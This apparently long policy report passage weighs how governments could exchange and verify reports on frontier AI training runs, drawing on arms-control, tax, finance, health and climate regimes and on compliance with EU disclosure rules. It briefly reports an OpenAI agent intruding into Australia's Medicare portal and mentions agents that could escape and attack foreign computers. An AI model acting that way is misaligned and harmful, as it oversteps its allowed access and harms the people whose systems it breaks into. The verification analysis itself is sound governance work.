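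The convention protects business secrets in several ways. States report Schedule 3 production only in broad ranges, such as 200 to 1,000 tonnes. A separate annex on confidentiality lets a state classify what it sends and limits access within the OPCW to staff who need it. These staff sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave. The OPCW still routinely gives the declarations to the other parties so that each can judge whether the others are complying. A regulator could also disclose training compute in ranges. For the example run, "between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP" would reveal much less to a rival than 4.8 × 10²⁵.

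During a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the inspected state may protect sensitive information by covering equipment, removing papers and logging off computer systems. Inspectors at a chemical plant can still examine the pipes, tanks and residues. The same protection would be awkward in a data centre, because most of the evidence about a training run is on the computers.

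### Missile launches

A notice can be useful even if it contains very little. In May 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to tell each other about every planned launch of a long-range ballistic missile from land or a submarine, because they feared that one side might mistake the other's test for an attack. The Hague Code of Conduct, which more than 140 states have joined since 2002, extends advance notice to other ballistic missiles and to space rockets. The code is a political commitment that isn't legally binding, and China has not joined.

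| Field | 1988 agreement | Hague Code |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Planned date, at least 24 hours ahead; the notice stays valid for four days | Planned launch window, before the launch |
| Type | No separate field | General class of missile or rocket |
| Launch site | Launch area; for a submarine, a quarter of an ocean or a named sea or bay | Launch area |
| Path | Coordinates of the planned impact area | Planned direction |

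Neither notice has to give the missile's purpose, payload or performance. The sender chooses the size of the impact area, and a submarine commander can keep the vessel's position secret. The notice still works because the other side's radars and satellites will detect the launch anyway. The other side needs only enough information to match the launch it detects with the one it was expecting.

A launch notice must also reach the radar crews. In January 1995 Norway and the United States launched a research rocket to study the northern lights. Norway had told Russia weeks earlier, but the notice did not reach the Russian radar crews. The rocket looked to them like a submarine-launched missile, and the alarm went up to President Yeltsin.

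A similar notice for the example run might read "above 10²⁵ FLOP, starting between 1 and 4 March, southern United States". It would expose almost no commercial secrets, but it would be less useful than a launch notice because foreign radar cannot detect the start of a training run. The recipient would have nothing to check the notice against and could not tell if one were missing. The notice would mainly tell other governments when to start asking questions.

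### The end of New START's data exchange

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, required far more detail. From 2011 the two governments exchanged a full database every six months, listing the number, type and location of their missiles, launchers and bombers. Each missile and bomber had its own identifying number. When one moved or changed status, its owner had to notify the other side, often within five days. By early 2023 they had exchanged about 25,000 notifications. Each side could also inspect the other up to 18 times a year, so neither could be sure that a false entry would go unnoticed.

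Russia and the United States stopped sharing information under New START in stages, years before the treaty ended. Inspections paused in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and in August 2022 Russia refused to let them restart. In February 2023, a year after it invaded Ukraine, Russia announced that it was suspending the treaty, and it stopped supplying data. The United States called the suspension legally invalid, but it withheld its own database that spring and stopped sending notifications in June. The treaty expired in February 2026 without a replacement.

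New START allowed withdrawal with three months' notice, but Russia stopped sending data without withdrawing. Finke recommends four months' notice for leaving an agreement that caps training compute, since the fastest frontier data centre took about that long to build. The Russian case suggests that a notice period gives limited protection, because a government can stop sending data without giving notice. The other side's remedy is usually to stop as well, which leaves both knowing less.

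The launch notices agreed in 1988 continued after Russia suspended New START. Russia and the United States stopped exchanging data under that treaty, but both said they would keep notifying each other of launches. The notices revealed little, and each side had its own reasons for wanting the other to receive them. For this reason, a modest duty may last longer than an ambitious one, although two cases are not much evidence.

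### Biological returns without checks

The Biological Weapons Convention has been in force since 1975 and has no inspectorate. In 1986 its members agreed to exchange information every year in "confidence-building measures", which they later expanded. Each government is supposed to report by 15 April on its high-security laboratories, biological defence research, unusual outbreaks of disease, relevant laws, past weapons programmes and vaccine factories. The reports go to a small UN office in Geneva, which shares them with the other members. Some governments also make theirs public.

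The members regard the returns as politically binding, but nobody checks them and a government that sends nothing faces no penalty. A little over half of the members filed a return in 2023 and 2024, compared with less than half for most of the scheme's history.

The returns that states do file may also be false. The Soviet Union filed them in the late 1980s while secretly running a very large biological weapons programme, which Russia acknowledged in 1992. Governments spent several years negotiating a protocol with inspections, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspections would put defence and commercial secrets at risk without catching determined cheats. Frontier developers could make much the same argument about their training methods.

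An honest return still has some value, since it gives other governments a contact point and a description they can compare with what they learn elsewhere. But if governments reported training runs on these terms, the runs most likely to be missing would be the ones others most wanted to know about.

### Is computation too different?

Much has been written comparing AI with nuclear technology, partly because of proposals for an AI inspectorate modelled on the IAEA. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history. Critics of the comparison object that AI is a general-purpose technology with uses throughout the economy, that it is digital and hard to detect, and that private companies lead its development. They add that AI is changing fast and that experts disagree about its risks.

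The objection about detection seems to me the strongest. Enriched uranium remains after production, and inspectors can weigh it. Before the attacks of June 2025, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%, and it had verified 432.9 kg of that. A training run uses electricity and chip time that nobody can recover and measure later. It leaves a model, which is easy to copy and hide, and records that the developer controls. Technical checks on compute may narrow this gap, but they would have to replace the physical evidence that nuclear inspectors get from the material itself.

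A meaningful threshold is also easier to set for nuclear material than for compute. The IAEA counts 8 kg of plutonium as roughly the amount from which a state could make a bomb, and the physics behind that figure does not change. No comparable amount of compute separates a safe model from a dangerous one. As training methods improve, developers can reach the same capability with fewer operations, so a sensible threshold may miss dangerous runs a few years later.

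The other objections are weaker. The chemical convention already covers thousands of private plants making ordinary products, so states can declare facilities that are commercially owned and used peacefully. Its members have also had to update its list of chemicals to keep up with new science. In 2019 they added the Novichok family of nerve agents, after one was used in a 2018 attack in Salisbury, England.

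Some supporters of the comparison look for a physical ingredient equivalent to uranium. Hatz finds that they usually choose advanced chips, which governments can count and trace through the supply chain. Few countries have many of these chips. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites estimates that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance and China about 15%. On those figures, an agreement between the two governments could cover roughly nine-tenths of the world's GPU cluster performance.

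Chips are still harder to control than uranium. Gomes also describes a smuggling network that used false shipping papers to move at least $160 million of restricted Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. At $30,000 each, that would be about 5,300 chips, roughly a quarter of the cluster in the example. Removing a published model's safeguards also takes so little computing that declarations of large clusters would not reveal it. Gomes nonetheless wants an international body for AI with a role similar to the IAEA's in nuclear energy, though not a copy of it.

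Hatz defends the comparison on different grounds. She argues that it can be useful even where the technologies differ, because it gives people precise terms for strategic problems and warnings about failed policies, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. If a successful nuclear rule would not work for AI, learning why is still useful. Her argument is a fair reason to study nuclear history, but it does not resolve objections to any particular proposal. Someone who wants to copy Code 3.1 still has to explain how an inspector would discover an undeclared run.

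Politics may matter as much as physics. According to Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the NPT became possible only after the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb. They doubt that a broad agreement on AI is likely until the major powers share an idea of what stability would mean. The 1988 launch agreement needed much less common ground, because both sides only had to want to avoid starting a war by mistake. The United States and China might share a similarly narrow interest in warning each other about runs whose agents could escape and attack foreign computers, but neither has offered to notify the other of a training run.

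## How do company facts reach other governments in tax, finance, health and climate regimes?

Tax authorities send each other reports about individual companies every year without being asked. Finance and climate treaties mostly require figures for a whole country, and health rules require facts about an outbreak or other emergency. Tax is therefore the best civil model for passing reports on training runs between governments, although its timetable is far too slow to give warning.

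### One company's tax report

A multinational company can cut its tax bill by recording profits in a low-tax country where it does little business. A tax office that sees only the local subsidiary's accounts may not notice. Since 2016, under a standard agreed by the OECD and the G20, large multinationals have had to file a "country-by-country report". The report gives figures for each country, including the group's revenue, profit, tax, employees and tangible assets. The OECD also wants groups to identify each entity that does business in each country.

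According to the OECD's *Country-by-country reporting for tax purposes*, the duty applies to groups with revenue of at least €750 million. When governments set this threshold, the OECD expected it to exempt 85 to 90% of multinational groups but cover groups that earn about 90% of corporate revenue.

Suppose a French AI company with revenue of €2 billion has subsidiaries in Japan and Brazil. Its report for the calendar year 2027 would travel as follows:

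1. The company files the report with the French tax authority by 31 December 2028. Mondaq's *Country by Country Reporting Update* gives the recommended deadline as one year after the financial year ends.
2. French officials use the report itself to see where the group has subsidiaries or taxable branches.
3. They send it to Japan and Brazil by 31 March 2029. The OECD's *Multilateral Competent Authority Agreement on the Exchange of Country-by-Country Reports* allows 15 months from the end of the financial year, or 18 months for the first year of exchange.
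4. If Japanese officials suspect an error, they tell France, which must use its powers under French law to deal with it.

France would send the report only to governments with which the agreement is in effect, which requires each side to have listed the other as a partner. The OECD's *Progress continues in strengthening tax transparency through country by country reporting* (2025) counts more than 120 jurisdictions with filing laws and more than 4,900 exchange relationships. Governments also review each other's performance every year, and the OECD's *Country‑by‑Country Reporting* (2026) covers 142 jurisdictions. Reviewers look at domestic law, the exchange of reports, and whether officials keep the reports confidential and use them properly.

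Japan could use the French company's report to decide whether to examine the group more closely, or to compile economic statistics. It could not raise the company's taxes based on the report alone, and if it tried, it would have to concede the increase in talks with France. But Japanese auditors could ask questions prompted by the report and then adjust the tax bill to reflect what they found.

### What happens after a leak

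If France concluded that Japan had seriously breached the confidentiality rules or misused reports, it would have to consult Japan, but could then suspend exchange immediately by written notice. The suspension would last until Japan showed, to the satisfaction of both sides, that it had done nothing seriously wrong or had fixed the problem. Leaving the agreement takes about a year.

Governments used a similar remedy in 2019, after hackers broke into Bulgaria's tax agency and the media received a large amount of its data. The OECD's *Statement on the data breach in the National Revenue Agency of Bulgaria* (2019) says the data included financial-account information that other countries had sent under a related exchange system. The Global Forum, which oversees such exchanges, suspended exchanges with Bulgaria and sent security experts. Switzerland withheld its 2018 account data until the Forum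 had validated Bulgaria's repairs, according to International Adviser's *Switzerland stops information exchange with Bulgaria*.

The United States has kept more control over which governments receive its reports. International Tax Review's *Should US multinationals expect their CbC data to remain confidential?* reported in 2017 that the country had declined to sign the multilateral agreement. It negotiates with one government at a time instead, and the IRS, the American tax authority, reviews each partner's data safeguards. The US Treasury argued in the Federal Register's *Country-by-Country Reporting* (2016) that its ability to pause exchange gave other governments an extra reason to protect the reports.

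Critics object that this system leaves out poorer countries. The Tax Justice Network (2017), a campaign group, said that a developing country must persuade a richer one to sign an agreement and may never see the reports if it fails. The group wanted these countries to demand the report from the local subsidiary instead. This fallback would be useful for AI too, since most frontier developers have offices in several countries, but it would not help a country where a company has only customers.

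The EU has gone further by making part of the information public. According to Mondaq's *Dutch Public Country-by-country Reporting*, a Dutch subsidiary whose foreign parent withholds the figures must publish what it has and explain that the parent did not provide the rest. The company may temporarily withhold information if publishing it would seriously harm its commercial position, but a general worry about competitors is unlikely to justify this.

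### The same route for a training run

If the French company carried out the example run of 4.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, almost none of the later steps would have a legal basis.

| Step | Tax report | Report on the training run today |
|---|---|---|
| Company files at home | National law requires it | EU law requires notice to the Commission; US federal law requires nothing |
| Common contents | One template and file format | None; even the rules for counting compute differ |
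| Authority to send it abroad | A tax convention and an exchange agreement | The EU may share it with a foreign regulator under a confidentiality arrangement, but need not |
| Choice of recipients | Countries where the group has a taxable presence | No rule |
| Limits on use | Risk assessment and statistics | No common limits |
| Response to a leak | Suspension, then proof of repairs | No common procedure |

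The missing exchange agreement is the biggest legal gap, but an agreement would achieve little unless each country also required its own developers to file. Tax negotiators had a further advantage, because many governments had already joined a general convention on tax assistance that allows automatic exchange, and AI has no such convention. Governments can use the tax convention for new subjects. For example, the OECD's *Tax Challenges Arising from the Digitalisation of the Economy* (2025) sets out an agreement for exchanging returns under the global minimum tax.

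The tax deadlines would also need replacing. If the run began on 1 March 2027, it would end around 9 May, but Japan might not receive the report until 31 March 2029, more than two years after training began. A report that late would still be good enough for statistics on the growth of compute, and it might expose a company that had told two governments different things, but it would not help anyone prepare for the model.

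A rule based on subsidiaries would also send the report to the wrong governments. Japan would receive it because the company has an office there, while a country whose power grid the model could attack might receive nothing. An agreement on training runs would need to base the choice of recipients on their exposure to the risk, or require a short notice to every member and the details to only some.

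Suspending a country's access after a leak would be riskier for AI reports than for tax reports. A country that goes without tax reports for a year loses some revenue at worst, but one that misses warnings about dangerous models may suffer an attack it could have prevented. Governments could suspend only the routine AI reports and keep sending emergency warnings.

### The IMF and the affairs of a single company

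The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which monitors economies and lends to governments in financial trouble, has a much more protective rule. Article VIII, section 5 of its founding treaty lets it require members to supply the data it needs, such as their reserves, trade and national income. But under the 1944 text held by the National Library of New Zealand, members have "no obligation to furnish information in such detail" that it discloses the affairs of individuals or corporations. Otherwise, the information they supply must be as detailed and accurate as practicable.

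American law restricts disclosure more than the IMF treaty does. Under the U.S. Code's *Obtaining and furnishing information to the Fund*, the president can make companies supply data for an IMF request, by subpoena if necessary, but officials may not pass the data on in enough detail to disclose the affairs of any person, including a corporation. The treaty only excuses the government from sending such details. The executive order accompanying the statute does not authorise agencies to hand over information that they must withhold for military security.

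If a treaty on AI copied the IMF's wording, it would clearly excuse a member government from giving the compute, dates, site or training data of any one run. In a country with only three frontier developers, even a total across them would often reveal facts about individual companies.

Suppose the three developers used 6 × 10²⁵, 4.8 × 10²⁵ and 0.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP last year, and the government reports only the total, 1.1 × 10²⁶. The second company can subtract its own 4.8 × 10²⁵ to get 6.2 × 10²⁵, which is within about 3% of its largest rival's figure. Statistical agencies often suppress a total if one contributor could use it to estimate another's figure to within a set margin, for instance 10%. This total would fail that test even though it covers three companies. A foreign government could do the same subtraction if the second company had published its compute.

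Timing causes a similar problem, as it does with licence counts under trade law. If only one of the three had a large enough cluster, a government could reasonably rely on the IMF's wording to refuse even to say whether a run above 10²⁶ FLOP was under way. It could still report the number of developers, its counting rules and, if enough other companies owned AI chips, perhaps the country's total stock of them.

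Pooling figures from several countries would protect companies better. For example, about 150 governments and other authorities tell the IMF in confidence which currencies they hold in reserve, and it publishes only combined totals. Pooled compute figures would show how fast training was growing worldwide, but Canada could not learn from them that a particular run was about to start. An AI treaty meant to warn of individual runs would have to drop the IMF's exception for company affairs and rely on confidentiality, as the tax agreement does.

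The IMF can sanction members that break their duties. In February 2013 it censured Argentina for inaccurate inflation and growth figures, and it lifted the censure in November 2016 after Argentina had improved the figures. A member that persistently breaks its duties can lose access to loans, then its votes and finally its membership. The threat of losing loans would have little effect on the United States or China, which do not borrow from the IMF.

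### Twenty-four hours' notice of an outbreak

The International Health Regulations, a treaty administered by the World Health Organization (WHO), have the shortest deadlines of these regimes. A government must assess reports of urgent events within 48 hours. It must then notify the WHO within 24 hours of finishing the assessment if the event meets at least two of four criteria: its effect on public health is serious, it is unusual or unexpected, it could spread to other countries, and it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. Governments must always notify the WHO of a few diseases, such as smallpox.

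The government must then keep sending details such as laboratory results, the source of the danger and the number of cases and deaths. If the source is a company's laboratory or food factory, these details may identify the company. The regulations protect patients' personal data but have no general exception for trade secrets.

A similar test would probably have covered the OpenAI agent's intrusion into Australia's Medicare portal, which was unusual and had already crossed a border. OpenAI had documented the incident by 12 August 2026. If it had told the American government by then, the government would have had until about 15 August to assess the incident and notify an international body, 26 days before OpenAI emailed Australia. But the health deadline starts only after a government has received a report. For many diseases, national law requires doctors and laboratories to make that report.

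Under Article 9, the WHO may use reports from other sources, such as doctors, journalists and other governments, without waiting for the country concerned to come forward. It must assess these reports and try to verify them with that country before it acts. The country must give an initial reply or acknowledgement within 24 hours, along with the public health information it has. If the country refuses an offer to work together, the WHO may share what it knows with other countries when the danger is great enough.

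These powers were partly a response to the SARS epidemic. The first cases appeared in southern China in November 2002, but China did not report the outbreak to the WHO until February 2003. The revised regulations took effect in 2007 but did not end late reporting. On 31 December 2019, the WHO's office in China found a notice about pneumonia cases on the website of Wuhan's health authority. The WHO asked for verification on 1 January and received information from Chinese officials on 3 January, later than the 24 hours allowed. Chinese laboratories had sequenced the new coronavirus by 5 January, but the first sequence became public only on 11 January.

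Governments have reasons to delay warning other countries. In November 2021 South Africa promptly reported the omicron variant of the coronavirus, and within days many countries had banned flights from southern Africa. A government that gave early notice of a dangerous AI model might likewise expect other countries to block the developer's products, or rivals to speed up their own work.

The right to use outside sources is probably the part of the health rules that would be most valuable for AI. An international body could take a tip from an employee or a foreign victim and ask the developer's government for an answer within a day. This would work better for accidents than for plans, because outsiders would rarely notice a training run that was going smoothly.

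### National totals under the Paris Agreement

The Paris Agreement on climate change requires governments to report greenhouse gas emissions and progress towards their targets. The first reports in the current format were due by 31 December 2024, and most countries must submit another every two years. The poorest countries and small island states can report at their discretion. Companies often supply the underlying figures under national law, but the government reports totals for the country and for categories such as electricity generation or cement.

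The example run would be too small to notice in such a report. If each of its 20,000 chips drew 1.4 kilowatts, including a share of cooling and other equipment, the cluster would use about 46 million kilowatt-hours in 69 days. Generating that much electricity from natural gas would emit roughly 18,500 tonnes of carbon dioxide. American emissions are around 6 billion tonnes a year, so the run would account for about 0.0003% of the national total.

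When a category contains very few companies, a government can mark the figure as confidential and include it in a larger total. The three AI developers present the same problem, although a climate report has many other emissions in which to hide one company's figure. Foreign officials can still look up the emissions of individual power stations and steelworks in the EU because EU law makes them public, though the Paris Agreement does not require such disclosure.

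Teams of experts from other countries review the reports. They check whether a government has followed the common methods, ask it to explain weak or missing figures, and recommend improvements. They do not inspect private factories or judge whether the country's target is ambitious enough. Other governments can then ask questions. A committee can take up the case of a country that has not filed a mandatory report, but the agreement requires the committee to be non-punitive. Many governments missed the 2024 deadline. The United States left the agreement in January 2026 and owes no more reports under it.

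The common methods are still worth copying. Climate reviewers can examine a country's emissions total because governments calculate it in a standard way, often by multiplying the amount of an activity, such as tonnes of coal burned, by the emissions per unit. A standard method for counting compute would let reviewers examine a country's figures in much the same way. Reviewers would still need access to company records to discover a run that the government had left out.

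| Regime | Who holds the fact | Do firm-level data travel? | Deadline | Power to ask | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax: country-by-country reports | The company, then its home tax authority | Yes, to partner governments where the group operates | 15 months after the financial year; 18 for the first exchange | Recipients can report errors and use the data to start further enquiries | Partners can suspend exchange |
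| Finance: IMF Article VIII, section 5 | Governments, central banks and companies | No duty to send data that disclose a company's affairs | Set by the IMF | The IMF can require national data | Censure, then loss of loans, votes and membership |
| Health: International Health Regulations | Doctors, laboratories and health authorities | Sometimes, if a company is the source of the danger | 24 hours after assessment | The WHO can seek verification; an initial reply is due in 24 hours | No penalty, but the WHO can share what it knows |
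| Climate: Paris Agreement | Companies and national agencies | Generally no; governments report totals | Every two years for most countries | Expert reviewers and other governments can ask questions | None; the committee is non-punitive |

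## Do developers comply, and can anyone check what they disclose?

Since August 2025, EU law has required developers to publish a summary of the training data for each new model. Most of the largest developers did not do so, at least while they faced no fines, though several smaller teams published good summaries. Outsiders can count the missing summaries, but they can't count missing notices about compute because those go to officials in confidence. Officials could check a declared compute figure fairly well using ordinary company records, but would find it much harder to discover an undeclared run.

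### Who published a training-data summary?

Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched in January 2026 for published summaries. They first checked Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI, and found none. They then found summaries from four other developers and a similar document that Microsoft had posted with its Phi-4 model.

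The researchers graded these documents by dividing the Commission's template into 242 checks, such as whether the developer gives its name and whether it gives a contact. Each document scored 1, 0.5 or 0 on each check, and important questions carried more weight. They averaged the scores into one grade for transparency, meaning the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct, and another for usefulness, meaning readers can find and understand it. One researcher scored each document and another verified the scores.

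| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 92.9% (A) | 97.1% (A+) |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87.0% (B+) | 94.7% (A) |
| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | 82.5% (B+) | 86.0% (B+) |
| Bielik v3 | SpeakLeash | 88.0% (B+) | 71.1% (C+) |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33.3% (D) | 24.5% (F) |

In its document on Phi-4, Microsoft left out whole sections of the template. When asked whether it had trained on public data, it wrote only that it follows the law on personal information. But Microsoft did not label the document as its EU summary, and it has until August 2027 to publish one because it released Phi-4 in December 2024.

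The grades measure how well a developer filled in the form, not how much it revealed. The template requires little detail about licensed data, for example, which is all Bria AI trained on. The researchers also graded the documents without auditing the underlying datasets.

Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) reached a similar result for three new model families. OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 3 and Mistral's 3-series models were all released after the duty began, each with only a short passage about training data. OpenAI's passage names three broad groups: public information from the internet, data from partners, and material from users, human trainers and researchers. The template requires much more, including a list of the web domains from which the developer took the most content. All three companies had promised to publish the summary when they signed the EU's Code of Practice.

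Open Future, a think tank that campaigns for open access to information, suggests that the companies were delaying because the Commission could not fine anyone until August 2026. It also suspects they did not want to reveal that they had all collected much the same public web pages. It argues that a completed form would expose no trade secrets. xAI, however, told a California court that the sources and sizes of its datasets were valuable secrets. Both could be partly right, because a company's licensed data and cleaning methods may be distinctive even if its web pages are not.

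In *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026), Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz argue that if small teams can complete the summary, well-funded companies can too. This is convincing about the cost of the paperwork, but it does not address the companies' other worry that a detailed summary might help a copyright holder sue them.

These counts were all made before the Commission could impose fines. In late August 2026, after it gained that power, the Commission was still questioning developers that had not published the form.

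### Do signatories of the EU Code disclose more?

Companies that have signed the Code publish somewhat more than other companies overall, but apparently not more about training. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores developers on how much they disclose, found that signatories scored an average of 11.2 points higher than non-signatories. Most of the difference comes from "downstream" disclosures, such as how people use a finished model. The average score across all the companies fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and training data and compute were among the subjects they disclosed least about.

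The Code probably did not cause the 11.2-point gap in average scores. The Commission published it midway through the index's research, and only five of the companies had not signed it. Scores also varied widely among the companies the index counts as signatories. IBM scored well, while xAI, which had signed only the Code's chapter on safety and security, scored badly.

*MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, compares 18 models from signatories with 21 from other developers. The signatories' average transparency score is slightly higher, at 27.6 against 26.3, but they do worse on the topics most closely related to training runs.

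| Subject | Signatories | Non-signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Use and deployment | 63.0% | 46.8% |
| Distribution and access | 76.8% | 84.9% |
| Architecture and properties | 93.5% | 100% |
| Training and data | 45.1% | 51.2% |
| Compute and energy | 5.6% | 16.7% |

This is probably because more of the non-signatories publish their models' weights, and developers who do so usually document how they built the model. The signatories' scores also depend on only four companies (Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI).

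A signatory could keep perfect records for the AI Office and still get a public score of zero for compute, so a low score does not show that it has broken the Code. Only the AI Office can find out whether the records exist.

### Why disclosure may change nothing

Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* that laws on training data can fail even when companies obey them. They describe three gaps: specification, enforcement and impact.

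The specification gap is a mismatch between a law's purpose and the facts it requires developers to disclose. California's AB 2013 requires a developer to say whether its data includes copyrighted material. A novelist who wants to know whether the data includes her novel would need "membership access", a way to submit a text and receive a yes or no. Neither AB 2013 nor the EU's AI Act provides this. Membership access would be hard to design, because someone would have to decide whether a paraphrase or translation of the novel counts.

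The enforcement gap arises when nobody makes companies disclose or checks whether their disclosures are true. Shen and colleagues point out that American officials rarely check food labels, which supporters of AI transparency often cite as a model. In 1994 the Food and Drug Administration tested random samples and found that 48% of products had inaccurate labels for vitamin A and C content. Officials later gave up random testing, and between 1998 and 2008 the agency won only two court injunctions over misleading labels.

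AB 2013 has the same weakness, because it puts no agency in charge. California's attorney general can probably enforce it under a general unfair competition law, with penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. A full disclosure might provoke a far more expensive copyright or privacy lawsuit, so a company could rationally disclose too little. The EU's much larger fines make that choice less attractive.

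The impact gap remains even if the disclosure is accurate. A customer who objects to a developer's use of copyrighted books can put pressure on the developer only by switching to another model, but every good model may have been trained on such books. Companies can also respond in ways that lawmakers did not intend. After the United States required food makers to label sesame as an allergen, more products listed it, partly because a company is less likely to be penalized for reporting too much than for reporting too little. AI developers could similarly list thousands of data sources without indicating which ones mattered.

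Shen and colleagues recommend that each disclosure serve one clear purpose and follow a standard format. They would make one agency responsible and give it enough staff and penalties that match the scale of the violation. They would also design disclosures for journalists, researchers and campaigners who can interpret them for the public, and avoid requiring claims that nobody can verify. They want more research on tests that could show whether a developer used a particular text.

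Their argument applies differently to compute, because the main reader of a compute notice is an official rather than a customer. The notice is useful if the official acts on it, such as by reserving evaluators or warning a cyber agency. A compute figure should also be easier to verify than a list of datasets, because a large computation occupies chips and uses electricity, and companies keep records of both.

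### Checking a declared figure

An official can estimate a run's compute from the hardware, without knowing anything about the model:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip actually achieves. For the example run, which lasts about 6 million seconds, this gives:

20,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 6 × 10⁶ = 4.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This equals the estimate from the model's parameters and training tokens. Real figures rarely match exactly. Erben and colleagues cite research in which the two methods differed by at most a factor of two, even though the researchers had to guess some inputs.

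They want developers to report both estimates, but prefer the hardware estimate as the main measure for regulation because it reveals less about a company's methods and outsiders can partly confirm it from public information or with the computing provider's help. They suggest that a notice to the Commission include the training time, the number and type of chips, the expected utilisation and basic facts about the model's design. They would accept averages for the whole cluster, because some hardware fails about every half hour in a cluster of 100,000 chips, and a separate log for each chip would be unwieldy.

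An official may not need the exact utilisation. Utilisation in language-model training is usually between 20% and 60%, which would put the example run between 2.4 × 10²⁵ and 7.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That whole range is above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ and below the American states' threshold of 10²⁶.

The official needs to know the number format, which is how many bits the chip uses to store each number. Chips typically calculate about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. If the company trained with 16-bit numbers but the official used the 8-bit speed, the hardware estimate would double to 9.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

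### What would a mismatch prove?

A mismatch gives officials a reason to ask for more records, but does not by itself prove that a company lied.

| What the official finds | Possible honest explanation | Record that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware estimate is 1.4 times the estimate from the model | The cluster did other work, or utilisation was lower than the official assumed | Job schedule and average utilisation |
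| Hardware estimate is twice the estimate from the model | The official assumed the wrong number format | Training configuration |
| Hardware estimate is a tenth of the estimate from the model | Only a tenth of the model's parameters are active at a time | Number of active parameters |
| Model performs far better than its compute suggests | Better algorithms or data, or training on another model's answers | Description of the training method |

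Some explanations are easy to test. An official should be doubtful if a company blames a 40% gap on broken chips. Hardware failed about every three hours while Meta trained Llama 3, but Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that these failures reduced utilisation by only about 1%.

A small mismatch can still decide whether a law applies. If the company in the longer, two-stage example left out the compute its model used to generate reinforcement-learning attempts, it would declare 6.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, while the hardware estimate would be 1.08 × 10²⁶. These figures differ by a factor of only 1.7, which is within the range researchers have seen between honest estimates, but they fall on opposite sides of the American threshold. The official would need a breakdown by stage, which the hardware estimate cannot supply because it measures only the chips' total work.

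Matching figures do not prove that a declaration is true, since the company may have supplied both. Outside records are better evidence. The example run should use about 46 million kilowatt-hours, so an electricity bill for half that amount would cast doubt on the declared number of chips or days. If the company rented its chips, the cloud provider would know how many it used and for how long. Erben and colleagues warn that officials may need new legal powers to obtain such records, unless the provider volunteers them.

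### Looking for undeclared runs

When a company declares a training run, an official knows which company, cluster and dates to ask about. If the run is undeclared, the official has to look for unexplained computing activity without those details.

Erben and colleagues suggest several ways to find hidden training runs. Regulators could keep a register of large clusters and their owners. Cloud providers could be required to identify customers who rent large amounts of computing, much as banks must identify account holders. An unusually capable model with no compute notice could prompt an inquiry, and employees could report a hidden run if the law protected them from retaliation. However, it is unclear whether the AI Act allows the Commission to make cloud providers identify their customers, and many clusters are outside Europe. Erben and colleagues conclude that comprehensive checks are probably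 not feasible without new laws or international agreements.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a more systematic way to check a data centre that inspectors already know about. The operator records what its chips have done, and inspectors verify as much of the record as they can. They then add up the chip-hours they cannot account for. If these are too few for a training run above the agreed limit, inspectors can conclude that no such run took place there.

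The share of a cluster's work that inspectors must account for depends heavily on the threshold. A cluster of 20,000 chips provides about 175 million chip-hours a year. At 40% utilisation, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP needs about 6.9 million chip-hours, or 4% of the total, so inspectors would have to account for more than 96% of the year's work to rule out a hidden one. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs about 69 million chip-hours, or 40%, so they would have to account for only a little over 60%. A higher threshold is much easier to verify, but it leaves more runs outside the rules.

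### How soon could governments check each other?

In a report published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Scher and Thiergart conclude that governments could probably verify many AI agreements even if they needed to do so very soon. This would require strong political will and some cooperation from the inspected countries. Inspectors could start immediately with simple methods, such as visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras. They could also interview staff and encourage whistleblowers.

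Most of the more technical methods would take years to develop. One of the quicker ones is a tamper-resistant processor attached to an AI chip, which could record what the chip does. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. Another method is to repeat part of a declared computation and compare the results, but this requires a data centre that both governments trust not to leak the data.

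In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about the future but were more cautious about the present. They judge that governments cannot yet verify compliance with rules about the computations inside data centres, but could probably do so after a few years of serious effort. They made deliberately pessimistic assumptions, for example that checks would have to cover small data centres as well as large ones, and that armed forces would use some of the computers.

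Their main proposal would let a government prove facts about a run without showing the model or data to its rival:

1. While the chips work, trusted equipment produces a cryptographic commitment, a short code that corresponds to the exact data and programs in use but does not reveal them.
2. The government later sends the encrypted data and programs to a neutral data centre that both sides have helped to build and inspect.
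3. Computers there confirm that the material matches the earlier code.
4. They run agreed tests on it, such as a calculation of the training compute, and release only the results.

Some leading chips already have security features that could produce these codes. A second option is to put new devices in the network that connects the chips. Harack and colleagues think engineers could design and install devices outside the chips in as little as several months, whereas new features inside the chips would take several years to reach enough data centres. They leave open how much the network equipment would cost and how long it would take to install on a large scale. Inspectors would also have to examine and monitor the hardware continuously to make sure nobody had altered it.

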